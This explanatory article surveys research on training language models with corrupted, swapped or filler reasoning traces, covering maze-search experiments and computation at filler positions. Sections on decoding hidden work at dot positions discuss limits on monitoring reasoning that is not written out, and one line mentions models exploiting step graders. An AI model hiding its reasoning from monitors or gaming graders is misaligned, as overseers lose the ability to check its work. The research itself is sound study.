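# Training language models on corrupted or meaningless reasoning traces

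## What a reasoning trace is and how researchers corrupt one

A language model is a program that continues text. Many current models write out some working before answering a question. This working is called a reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought or intermediate tokens. Developers train models to write traces because this raises accuracy on mathematics, programming and other problems that take several steps. People also read the traces to find where a model went wrong or to look for signs of misbehaviour.

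Since 2024 several research groups have tested whether reasoning traces help because the reasoning in them is correct. They corrupt traces on purpose, train models on them, and measure how well the models then answer. The models often still answer well. How much this result means depends on how a model produces a trace, what the training rewards, what exactly the researchers corrupted, and which other scores they compared the result with.

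### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. The models in these experiments are transformers, a type of neural network with a fixed number of layers. To produce one token, the network passes the whole text so far through its layers once and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The trace is therefore part of the input when the model writes the answer, so the answer can depend on any token in the trace.

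Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a shop has left if it starts with 4 boxes of 6 and sells 9. If the model first writes "24", that number becomes part of its input and the model can subtract 9 from it, whereas a model that answers at once has to multiply and subtract within a single pass.

This hardly matters for two operations, but it does for long calculations, because a pass has only so many layers and a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper bounds on the longest chain of computation that Google's Gemma 3 models can run between one readable token and the next. The bounds were 4,490 elementary operations in sequence for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve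 Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) makes the general point that the network's depth limits the number of sequential steps when there is no trace, and that with T intermediate tokens the number can rise to T. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a trace that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds real power on sequential problems.

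This argument is about how tokens carry information from one pass to the next. It doesn't depend on the tokens forming sentences or spelling out a derivation that a person would accept.

### How models learn to write traces

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example outputs and train a model to reproduce them token by token. Each example has three parts: a problem, a trace and a solution. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper against treating traces as thoughts, list the usual suppliers of traces: paid annotators, search algorithms that log their own steps, and other language models. If x is the question and y₁ to y_N are the tokens of the trace followed by the answer, training minimises

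$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} -\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x)$$

which is the standard loss as Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, write it. At each position the model sees the question and the example's earlier tokens, and training makes the example's next token more probable.

This loss has no term for whether a step is correct, so tokens in wrong steps count as much as tokens in right ones. The model also learns to predict each answer with that example's trace in its context. If the trace is meaningless but the answer is right, the model has to get the answer from the question or from any useful information left in the trace.

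Distillation is fine-tuning a student model on examples written by a stronger teacher model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used its large reasoning model to improve several smaller ones this way. Developers usually discard teacher outputs with wrong final answers before training. This filter doesn't check the individual steps, so a "correct" trace in a distillation experiment often means only that the final answer was right.

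Reinforcement learning works on the model's own outputs. The model attempts a question many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more probable. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on the final answer. The method that recurs in these experiments is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes. For each question the model produces a group of outputs, and the score of output i is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

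$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16 outputs. If 4 of the 16 are right and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right output scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right outputs more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, within limits on how far one update can move the model. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the question contributes nothing to training.

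Every token of an output gets the same score, whether it belongs to the trace or the answer. An output that makes a mistake in the middle but still answers 15 pencils is reinforced as strongly as a flawless one. In the alternative, process supervision, a second model grades each reasoning step, and a token's score depends on the grades of the steps from that point on. DeepSeek chose not to use such graders for reasoning, on the grounds that models learn to exploit them. Its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, got one reward for the right answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags.

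Developers commonly fine-tune a model first and then train it with reinforcement learning. Researchers introduce corrupted traces during fine-tuning because in that stage the developer chooses the text the model will imitate.

### Six versions of one trace

Earlier studies put corrupted reasoning in prompts without training the model. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) gave an OpenAI model worked examples with invalid reasoning. The model solved 39.5% of a sample of school word problems, compared with 48.5% when the examples had valid reasoning and 15.4% when they had none. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) found much the same on a harder set of tasks. Wang's model still wrote mostly sound reasoning despite the invalid examples. Fine-tuning on corrupted traces is a harsher test, because the model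 learns to write corrupted traces itself.

Here is the pencil problem as it might appear in six different training sets.

| Version | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 × 6 = 24 . 24 − 9 = 15 . | 15 |
| Wrong step | 4 × 6 = 28 . 28 − 9 = 19 . | 15 |
| Wrong answer | 4 × 6 = 24 . 24 − 9 = 15 . | 12 |
| Tokens shuffled | = 24 9 . × 15 4 − . 24 6 = | 15 |
| Swapped | 7 + 5 = 12 . 12 × 3 = 36 . | 15 |
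| Filler | . . . . . . . . . . . . | 15 |

The error in the table carries forward because the next line uses 28 instead of 24. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, automated this kind of corruption on GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems. They first sorted 601 wrong outputs from their own model into six kinds of mistake, including bad arithmetic, a made-up number, a wrong operator and a forgotten step. A program then inserted one such mistake into a correct trace and recalculated everything after it. In one example, 6 × 2 becomes 10.41722, and the recalculated class size is 15.626 students.

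They also varied the trace and the answer independently. A bad trace could keep its own bad answer (19 pencils) or get the true one back (15), and a good trace could get a false answer, as in the "wrong answer" row. Other researchers use "wrong-answer trace" to mean one in which the teacher model got the answer wrong on its own. Yu and colleagues collected traces of this kind, as did Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. Such a trace contains a real error, possibly only one and possibly late, and much of the rest may be correct.

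Researchers also shuffle traces, and the result can range from readable steps in the wrong order to complete gibberish. Li and colleagues put whole reasoning steps in random order. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) scrambled individual tokens in the opening part of the trace and left the remaining sentences intact in all but the most extreme setting.

A swapped trace is a well-formed trace taken from a different problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled the traces across the whole training set, so that each problem kept its own correct solution but was paired with another problem's trace. Puduppully and colleagues added a variant in which the other problem needed the same number of operations, so that the trace's length would fit.

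These corruptions preserve different amounts of the original trace. The shuffled row still contains the numbers 24 and 15, so a model could learn to extract the answer from it. The swapped row has none of the right numbers but keeps the form of a calculation. Filler leaves only extra positions for the network to compute over. A high score after shuffling is therefore weaker evidence that the trace's content is unnecessary than the same score after swapping.

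### What to compare the score with

Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch on synthetic school problems. With swapped traces, the model answered 81.7% of problems correctly at the difficulty it had trained on, while the same model trained on questions and answers alone scored 87.6%. On average, swapped traces were slightly worse than no traces, and most of the 81.7% reflects how many of these problems a small network can solve without writing anything down. The answer-only baseline separates what the trace contributed from what the model would have learned from the answers anyway. Scores also need to be compared with guessing, because a program that always answers zero scores about 15% on this benchmark. A model that scores 16% on the hard problems has therefore shown almost no skill.

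When researchers start from a model that is already competent, they also need its score before the extra training. Li and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which averaged 54.2% on four mathematics benchmarks (one table in the paper has 56.7%, but the four scores beside it average 54.2%). Fine-tuning on correct traces took it to 66.3%, and on traces that all ended in wrong answers to 63.1%. One can report that the second model reached 95% of the first one's accuracy, but the untrained model had already reached 82% of it. The more informative figure is the share of the gain kept:

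$$\text{share of the gain kept} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{corrupted}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{untrained}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{correct}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{untrained}}}$$

Here the share of the gain is 8.9 points out of 12.1, or about 74%. A share of 1 means that corruption did not reduce the gain, 0 means that training on the corrupted traces did not improve accuracy, and a negative share means that it lowered accuracy. Yu and colleagues report both figures for their experiment, 97.7% of the accuracy and 94.7% of the gain, and the two nearly agree.

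The share is mostly noise when correct traces themselves raise the score by only a point or two, because the denominator is tiny. A high share also doesn't show that the traces caused the gain, which may come from practice with the type of question or the required answer format. Only an answer-only run can settle that, and not every study includes one. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and scores no better than chance before training, so the comparison that matters is with answer-only training.

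### Right answer, valid trace, causal use

Three questions about a model's output are easy to confuse: whether the answer is right, whether the trace is a valid derivation for this problem, and whether the trace caused the answer. Suppose a model writes the "wrong step" row from the table, 28 and then 19, and answers 15. The answer is right and the trace is invalid, but reading the output doesn't show whether the trace influenced the answer.

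Researchers can check an answer against an answer key, but checking whether a trace is valid takes a program that encodes the problem's structure, which is why several of these experiments use mazes or artificial word problems. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a checker that replays a maze search entry by entry and rejects the trace if, for example, it steps into a wall. The checker in Puduppully and colleagues confirms that each step uses the quantities the problem prescribes. It rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even when the correct and incorrect quantities both equal 21, but it does not check which operation combines the quantities, so a trace can occasionally pass and still end in a wrong answer. No comparable checker exists for the long traces that large models write in ordinary English.

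To find out whether a model uses its trace to reach an answer, researchers have to alter the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out that a trace can come before the answer without having produced it. They cut traces short, inserted mistakes or replaced the text with rows of dots, and checked whether the answer changed. Cutting the trace short changed more than 60% of answers on a set of algebra problems, but fewer than 10% on three sets of school science questions. The effect also depends on which part of the trace is altered. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family answered questions about documents. Replacing the right answer inside the trace with a wrong one made between 40% and 64% of previously correct answers wrong, even though the documents were still in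 view. Deleting a step did so for only 5% to 16%.

A trace can be valid or invalid whether or not the model relies on it. A model can write a flawless derivation of an answer it would have given anyway. It can also depend heavily on a trace that no checker would pass, for instance by picking 24 out of a scrambled line. The training experiments measure accuracy and, where a checker exists, validity. Puduppully and colleagues state that their experiments do not measure whether the trace faithfully records the computation behind the answer. Results from such experiments may also not carry over to ordinary models. Training on swapped traces rewards a model for ignoring them, so the fact that it does is poor evidence about a model whose training traces contained the numbers it needed.

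## Rows of dots in place of reasoning

Filler is the most extreme corruption, because a row of dots contains nothing a model could copy or be misled by. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters that had not been trained with dots. They replaced its traces on eight sets of multiple-choice questions with rows of "..." tokens, some as long as the longest of 100 traces it had written for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any set, and on some it fell slightly as the rows got longer. Real traces had raised the same model's accuracy on algebra problems from 28% to 43%.

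This could mean that transformers can't use empty positions, or only that this model had never learned to. Later work showed that transformers can use them, but mainly for problems that split into parts.

### Wider but not deeper

A transformer computes a vector, which is a list of numbers, for every position in the text at every layer. If $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position t after layer ℓ, then

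$$h_t^{(\ell)} = f_\ell\left(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

Each vector depends only on vectors in the layer below at the same or earlier positions, so the longest path from the question to the answer in a model with L layers has L steps. A hundred dots add a hundred vectors to every layer. The network can compute something different at each one, but it computes the vectors in each layer in parallel, so the longest path still has L steps.

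A written trace avoids this limit because its tokens carry results back to the bottom layer. Dots can't do this because they are the same whatever the network has just computed.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, chose a puzzle that suits this kind of parallel work. In 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For example, 01, 10, 73 and 27 form six pairs, whose sums are 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. Each dot can add one pair in a single layer. In the next layer, each dot checks whether another string would bring its sum to 00, as 27 does for 83. The answer position then checks all the dots for a match. No dot depends on another's result, so a longer list needs more dots but no more layers.

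Suppose a ball is under cup 2 in a row of five, and someone swaps cups 2 and 5, then 5 and 1, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 4. A written trace can record where the ball is after each swap: 5, 1, 1, 4. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next swap, so this works for a game of any length. Dots can't record the ball's position. The network could still save steps by merging neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. But longer games need more rounds, and the network has a fixed number of layers in which to do them.

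Complexity theory makes this precise with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve if some of their gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Transformers that answer immediately can't solve anything outside TC⁰. Pfau and colleagues explain that a polynomial number of dots doesn't change that, because the matching circuit gets bigger but stays polynomial in size and fixed in depth. Under standard conjectures, the cup game and checking whether two points in a network are connected are both outside TC⁰. By contrast, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its written trace can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by keeping the machine's state and memory in the tokens it writes.

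Within TC⁰, dots can still make a difference. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether there are three strings that fit together, which involves three nested choices. A problem with k nested choices over an input of length n can be solved with nᵏ dots, one for each combination, whereas a transformer without dots probably can't handle deep nesting. Pfau and colleagues left open whether dots are enough for everything in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that they are, for a slightly idealised transformer. They also showed that the network can go beyond TC⁰ and solve the connectivity problem if it can repeat a block of its layers and the number of repeats grows with the logarithm of the input's length. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes the same contrast as one between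 "wider" parallel computation and deeper sequential computation.

The distinction has some experimental support. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), written reasoning improved results only on benchmarks built from problems thought to be hard to solve in parallel, not on problems in TC⁰.

### Training models to use empty tokens

These proofs are about what a network could compute with some setting of its weights. They don't show that training will find such a setting, and the experiments by Pfau and colleagues suggest that it usually doesn't without help.

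The researchers trained a small version of Meta's Llama model, with 34 million parameters and four layers, from random weights on 10 million puzzles. For the dots condition, half the training examples had dots between the puzzle and the answer, and the other half had a real trace that listed the sum of every pair. They tested the model on puzzles with dots only. They gave the answer-only baseline five times as many passes through its training data, to rule out too little training as the cause of a low score.

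| Task | No intermediate tokens | Filler | Real trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, 12 strings of three digits | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| 2SUM-Transform | 78.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% |

The researchers describe 66% as near random. With only six strings, the model learned the puzzle equally well with and without dots. The gap appeared as the lists got longer, and also on short lists when each string had more digits.

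The other task, 2SUM-Transform, tests a different use of empty positions. The model has to count the pairs of strings that add up to zero, but the researchers shifted every digit by a hidden amount and put a code for the shifts at the end of the input. A position can't use tokens that come after it, so the model can't start the work while reading the strings. The filler is the shifted input repeated with dots in between, which gives the network positions where both the strings and the code are available. Filler kept about 90% of the advantage that real traces had over answering immediately. The scores are the best of five runs because results varied a lot between runs. Always giving the most common answer would score 63%.

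Pfau and colleagues tested whether the 3SUM model computed anything at the dots by freezing all of it except the last attention layer, which they retrained to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. That fits the pair-by-pair method, since 14 strings form 91 pairs and 60% of the model's 184 dots is about 110. On an easier version of the task, which the model could solve without dots, 2% of them were enough for a perfect score.

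The real traces in the training data were essential. When the researchers trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, the same as with no intermediate tokens. They also tried replacing the pair-by-pair traces with more natural correct traces, which add up the first digits of a triple and go on to the next digits only if the first ones sum to zero, so later steps depend on earlier results. In eight of nine runs, the model learned nothing from these traces that it could use with dots. The ninth run scored above 95%, but it still scored 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly needed them.

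A probable reason is that an answer of "true" or "false" gives the network very little information about which sums to compute at 184 positions. The pair-by-pair traces supply a target for each sum, and the network can then compute the same sums at the dots. In most ordinary human reasoning, each step depends on earlier ones, so training on it may not teach a model to use filler.

In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal and colleagues (2024) introduced empty tokens much earlier, during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text. They added a pause token to the model's vocabulary and inserted it at random places in ordinary text. The loss function skips every position where the next token is a pause, so the model learns to read text that contains pauses but not to write them. When Goyal and colleagues used pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, a model with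 one billion parameters improved on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a passage in a given text, and 8 on a test of common sense, but only 1 on the school word problems of GSM8K.

A written solution helps much more on GSM8K. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites a 2021 experiment in which a six-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% after it was fine-tuned to answer without intermediate steps. Pauses can also supplement a written trace. *Learning to Insert [PAUSE] Tokens for Better Reasoning* describes a method that inserts them where the model is least confident about the next token, and reports gains of up to 4.7 points on GSM8K.

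### Gains without special training

Later, larger models benefited from filler without being trained to use it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and made them answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% this way and 51.0% with the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. Dots, "lorem ipsum" placeholder text and repeating the problem five times all worked about as well as counting. Older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no significant change with filler, consistent with the 2023 result.

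Telling a model it will have extra space to think might improve its answers even if that space is never provided. Greenblatt tested this by announcing filler and then leaving it out, and Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, almost exactly its score without filler. Filler also helps much less than written reasoning. With up to 12,000 tokens of its own reasoning, the same model solved 90.6% of the problems.

The effect is larger on questions that chain facts together. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as what the state flower is of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the age at which Pushkin died. Answering this takes three lookups, each using the result of the one before. Counting to 300 raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions and from 46% to 60% on two-hop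 questions. Claude Opus 4 went from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions but only from 5% to 7% on three-hop ones. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

These gains are consistent with the theory, which only rules out gains on chains of lookups too long for the network's layers. Three lookups can fit into a deep network, even though they must happen in sequence, and filler could help by giving the network more positions at which to attempt each one. The failure at four hops doesn't show where the limit of depth lies, because recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt supplied tables of the facts and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 answered all the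 two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

The benefit varies widely between models. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, using the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 gained 10 points on four-digit multiplication and 11 on nested arithmetic, while GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, showed no significant improvement on either. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had little room to improve, since it already got 99.8% of the arithmetic right without filler or written reasoning.

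The choice of filler also affects accuracy, which counts against the idea that dots are just neutral space. With Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, random numbers and the digits of pi lowered multiplication accuracy when the prompt had no worked examples and raised it when there were ten. In a newer Qwen model, lists of animals or fruits cut multiplication accuracy to almost zero because the model wrote long replies instead of using the short answer format.

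Baherwani and colleagues also tried to strengthen the effect in Qwen3-235B by training. Under reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers, the model soon began choosing certain fillers over others for multiplication, such as the NATO alphabet and the names of colours. Yet the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts was only 1.07 percentage points higher than without filler. Supervised fine-tuning didn't transfer the ability in any configuration they tried. So it is hard to teach even a large pretrained model to use filler through direct training, as it was with the small Llama.

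### Decoding the dot positions

The dots look the same whatever the network computes at them, but researchers with access to its internal vectors can search those for the missing steps. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, did this with two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose tasks with intermediate values that are easy to name. One question asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, so the model has to find 74 and 6 before answering 80. Another task gives a list of equations, for example bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, and asks for 2 × cad − 29.

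| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| One recalled fact plus a given number | 54%, 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two atomic numbers | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| A letter in the name of an unnamed city or element | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| Chain of equations (easier for Kimi K2) | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

Filler before the question didn't help. This is expected if the computation happens at the filler positions, because the model hasn't read the question yet when it processes them.

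Brauer and colleagues read the vectors with the logit lens, which takes the vector at some layer and position and applies the step that normally turns the top-layer vector into probabilities for the next token. When there were ten dots and two atomic numbers to add, the first number showed up most clearly at the early dots and the second at later ones. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, the two numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so it had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

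A value can be readable in a network without affecting its answer. To test for an effect, the researchers ran the model on pairs of questions that shared the given number but differed in the fact, and copied what the network had stored at the dot positions from the first run into the second. With 100 dots, the first run's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens in the second, and the model gave it outright in 13% of cases. For sums of two atomic numbers, copying only the 12 positions where the lens could read the first number had 93% of the effect of copying all 53 filler positions, and copying the other 41 had little effect. The stored content clearly influences the answer but, given the low rate of outright swaps, is seldom enough to determine it.

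The researchers built a decoding procedure that needs no training and no knowledge of the right values. It applies the lens at every dot in the upper half of the network, subtracts the average over many questions to remove tokens that always appear, and adds up what remains to produce a list of 50 candidates. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then guesses from this list what the first was working out. On questions that DeepSeek V3 had answered correctly, Sonnet's top two guesses included the recalled fact 94% of the time, both atomic numbers 82% of the time, and the middle value in the chain of equations 83% of the time.

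Sonnet inferred some of the hidden steps rather than reading them directly from the list. Both atomic numbers were the top two numbers on the list in only 35% of cases, and Sonnet often worked them out from element names elsewhere on the list. When the researchers replaced the true numbers on the list with random ones, Sonnet still recovered both in 39% of cases. The equations offer no such clues, and Sonnet added almost nothing to the 82% that the list gave directly. The success also depends on tasks whose hidden steps correspond to single words or numbers, and on models that aren't trying to hide anything, which limits its use for monitoring models for hidden reasoning.

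The lens also showed how width differs from depth. On the equations without filler, the intermediate values appeared in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Filler computation therefore looked more like a single pass spread over many positions than like an unwritten derivation, though this comparison covers only one task and one model.

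Some of the gains from filler don't come from computation at the dots. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from drawing on any earlier text, and filler still helped on multiplication without worked examples. Those positions had no access to the numbers being multiplied, so the model can't have used them to work on the problem. The researchers suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or helped by moving the answer to a later position.

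## Maze solvers trained on the search records of other mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues found that transformers trained to write swapped traces before solving a maze did about as well as transformers trained on correct ones, even though swapped traces can mislead a model. Unlike a row of dots, a swapped trace is genuine working for a different problem. On new mazes of the type used in training, the model trained on correct traces solved 79.9% and the model trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%, although none of the traces the swapped-trace model wrote was valid for its maze. The same network trained only on mazes and solutions solved 10.0%.

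The work was released as a preprint in 2025 and published in 2026 in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, which certified it for presentation at a conference. The early and later versions report quite different numbers for some comparisons, which helps show which findings are reliable.

### Turning a search into text

The correct traces are logs of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. Each square of the maze is free or a wall, and a path can go up, down, left or right. For every square n that the search reaches, A\* calculates

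$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is an estimate of the moves still needed. The estimate here is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the square and the goal, ignoring walls. A\* keeps an open list of squares it has reached but not yet explored, and a closed list of squares it has explored. At each step it picks an open square with the lowest f, moves it to the closed list and adds that square's free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it closes the goal.

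Take a grid of three by three squares with the start at 0 0, the goal at 2 0 and a wall at 1 0, directly between them. The log looks like this:

| Square explored | g + h | Records in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 + 2 | close 0 0 c0 c2, create 0 1 c1 c3 |
| 0 1 | 1 + 3 | close 0 1 c1 c3, create 1 1 c2 c2, create 0 2 c2 c4 |
| 1 1 | 2 + 2 | close 1 1 c2 c2, create 2 1 c3 c1, create 1 2 c3 c3 |
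| 2 1 | 3 + 1 | close 2 1 c3 c1, create 2 0 c4 c0, create 2 2 c4 c2 |
| 2 0 | 4 + 0 | close 2 0 c4 c0 |

A "create" record adds a square to the open list, and a "close" record moves it to the closed list. Each record gives the square's coordinates, then g and h, each prefixed with "c" for cost. After exploring 0 1, the search can continue to 1 1, where f is 4, or to 0 2, where f is 6. It picks 1 1 and never explores any of the three squares where f is 6. The answer follows the trace as a list of squares: plan 0 0, plan 0 1, plan 1 1, plan 2 1, plan 2 0.

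Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced this format in *Beyond A\** (2024), where they trained transformers of 15 to 175 million parameters from random weights. With 100,000 training examples or fewer, even their smallest model trained on traces clearly beat much larger answer-only models, and the gap widened as the mazes grew. On more than 90% of test mazes, the models trained on traces reproduced logs thousands of tokens long without a wrong token. Lehnert and colleagues concluded that these models carry out the search as they write it, while an answer-only model must learn direct correlations between mazes and paths, many of them spurious.

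Two follow-ups already suggested that the log needn't be faithful. Lehnert and colleagues had a model write many logs for each puzzle in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto docks, and retrained it on the shortest ones that ended in an optimal solution. After three rounds, the model, called Searchformer, solved 93.7% of test puzzles optimally with logs 26.8% shorter on average than those of A\*. In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) randomly deleted the close records, the costs, some of the create records or the entire log from training examples. On mazes of 30 by 30 squares, their model found a shortest path for 97.6% of test mazes, compared with 93.3% for a model trained on complete logs. But these logs still came from the same maze as the solution they were paired with. If the benefit comes from carrying out the search, a log from another maze should not help.

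### The test

Valmeekam and colleagues used the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights and a vocabulary cut to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They generated 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares and solved each one with A\*. Then they trained separate models on the solutions alone, on correct traces with solutions, and on swapped traces with solutions. Training ran for 250,000 steps of eight examples, or about four passes through the data.

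In the swapped set, each maze kept its own solution but was paired with another maze's log. Since the maze doesn't help predict its paired log, all a model can learn about the logs is what they look like in general.

Each model was tested on 1,000 unseen mazes from each of five generators. Wilson's algorithm, Kruskal's algorithm and a depth-first algorithm (DFS) all make mazes with only one route between any two squares without backtracking. Wilson's is equally likely to produce any such maze, Kruskal's tends to make short dead ends, and DFS makes long corridors. The drunkard's walk makes cave-like mazes with open chambers and loops. The Searchformer-style generator, which follows Lehnert and colleagues, puts walls on a random 30% to 50% of the squares and discards the easiest mazes. One group of models was trained on Wilson mazes and another on Searchformer-style mazes, so the other four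 types were out of distribution for each group.

A solution counts as correct if it is a legal path from start to goal. The trace checker keeps its own open and closed lists as it replays the log. It rejects a create record if the square is a wall or doesn't border the last square explored. It rejects a close record if the square isn't on the open list or doesn't have the lowest f. The goal must be on the closed list at the end. In the small maze above, "create 1 0" would fail because 1 0 is a wall, and exploring 0 2 before 1 1 would fail because 0 2 has a higher f.

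A swapped trace normally fails at its first record, which explores the start of another maze. The model trained on swapped Wilson traces wrote traces that failed the same way. The first error was a square missing from the open list in 59% of its responses and a wall in 31%, and the remaining 10% broke the format. The model had learned to write well-formed traces about 90% of the time, but none of them matched the maze it was given.

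### Swapped traces on unfamiliar mazes

Swapped traces lead by 3.4 points on Wilson mazes, which is too little to mean much, but the difference is large for models trained on Searchformer-style mazes.

| Test mazes | Correct traces: solved | Correct traces: valid among solved | Swapped traces: solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 40.8% | 89.0% | 45.8% |
| Kruskal | 44.6% | 93.0% | 51.0% |
| DFS | 19.9% | 85.4% | 29.0% |
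| Drunkard | 62.1% | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| Searchformer-style | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% |

The model trained on swapped traces scored higher on all five maze types, by about 33 points on the last two. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training from different random weights, and the swapped model again scored higher on every type, with 87.8% against 66.3% on Drunkard mazes and 86.8% against 64.9% on Searchformer-style ones. In a third run, with a different shuffle of the traces, it scored 92.5% and 86.4% on those two types. Chance in the starting weights or the shuffle therefore doesn't explain the gap.

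Part of the explanation may be that correct logs are hard to write. Across all five types, 31% of the correct-trace model's logs broke the format at some point, compared with 4% of the swapped model's. A model that has learned to base its answer on the log has little usable information once the log becomes malformed. The swapped model doesn't have this problem because its log never contained the route.

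This table has no answer-only score for models trained on Searchformer-style mazes, so it can't show how much swapped traces help. The closest substitute is an answer-only model from Su and colleagues, which found a shortest path for 30% of 30 by 30 mazes of this type. It had only 15 million parameters and 100,000 training examples, but it was given 64 attempts at each maze. Swapped traces therefore probably beat answer-only training here, as they did on Wilson mazes.

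Transformers can learn to solve mazes without traces if the training objective is changed. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) trained a model to fill in randomly hidden tokens from the others rather than always predict the next token, so it had to predict moves far ahead and far back along the path. With 8 million parameters and no traces, it solved 85.5% of the 30 by 30 mazes from Lehnert's dataset, compared with 70.2% for a model of 175 million parameters trained on A\* logs. On DFS mazes of that size, the new objective raised answer-only accuracy from 18.8% to 93.8%. Answer-only training therefore does badly at least partly because next-token prediction is a poor way to learn paths, and swapped traces may somehow make up for that. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that a trace works as an addition to the prompt that happens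 to make a right answer more likely, whether or not a person can make sense of it.

### How far the result depends on the set-up

Results from earlier runs and further controls are less uniform. This table shows the share of problems each model solved. The models were tested on the type of problem they had trained on, except that the Sokoban test used puzzles with longer solutions.

| Training data | Answer only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
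|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 Wilson mazes | 4.0% | 50.1% | 51.6% |
| Early run on more Wilson mazes | 3.3% | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| 500,000 Wilson mazes, later version | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| 50,000 Searchformer-style mazes | not reported | 47.0% | 23.4% |
| 500,000 Searchformer-style mazes, later version | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
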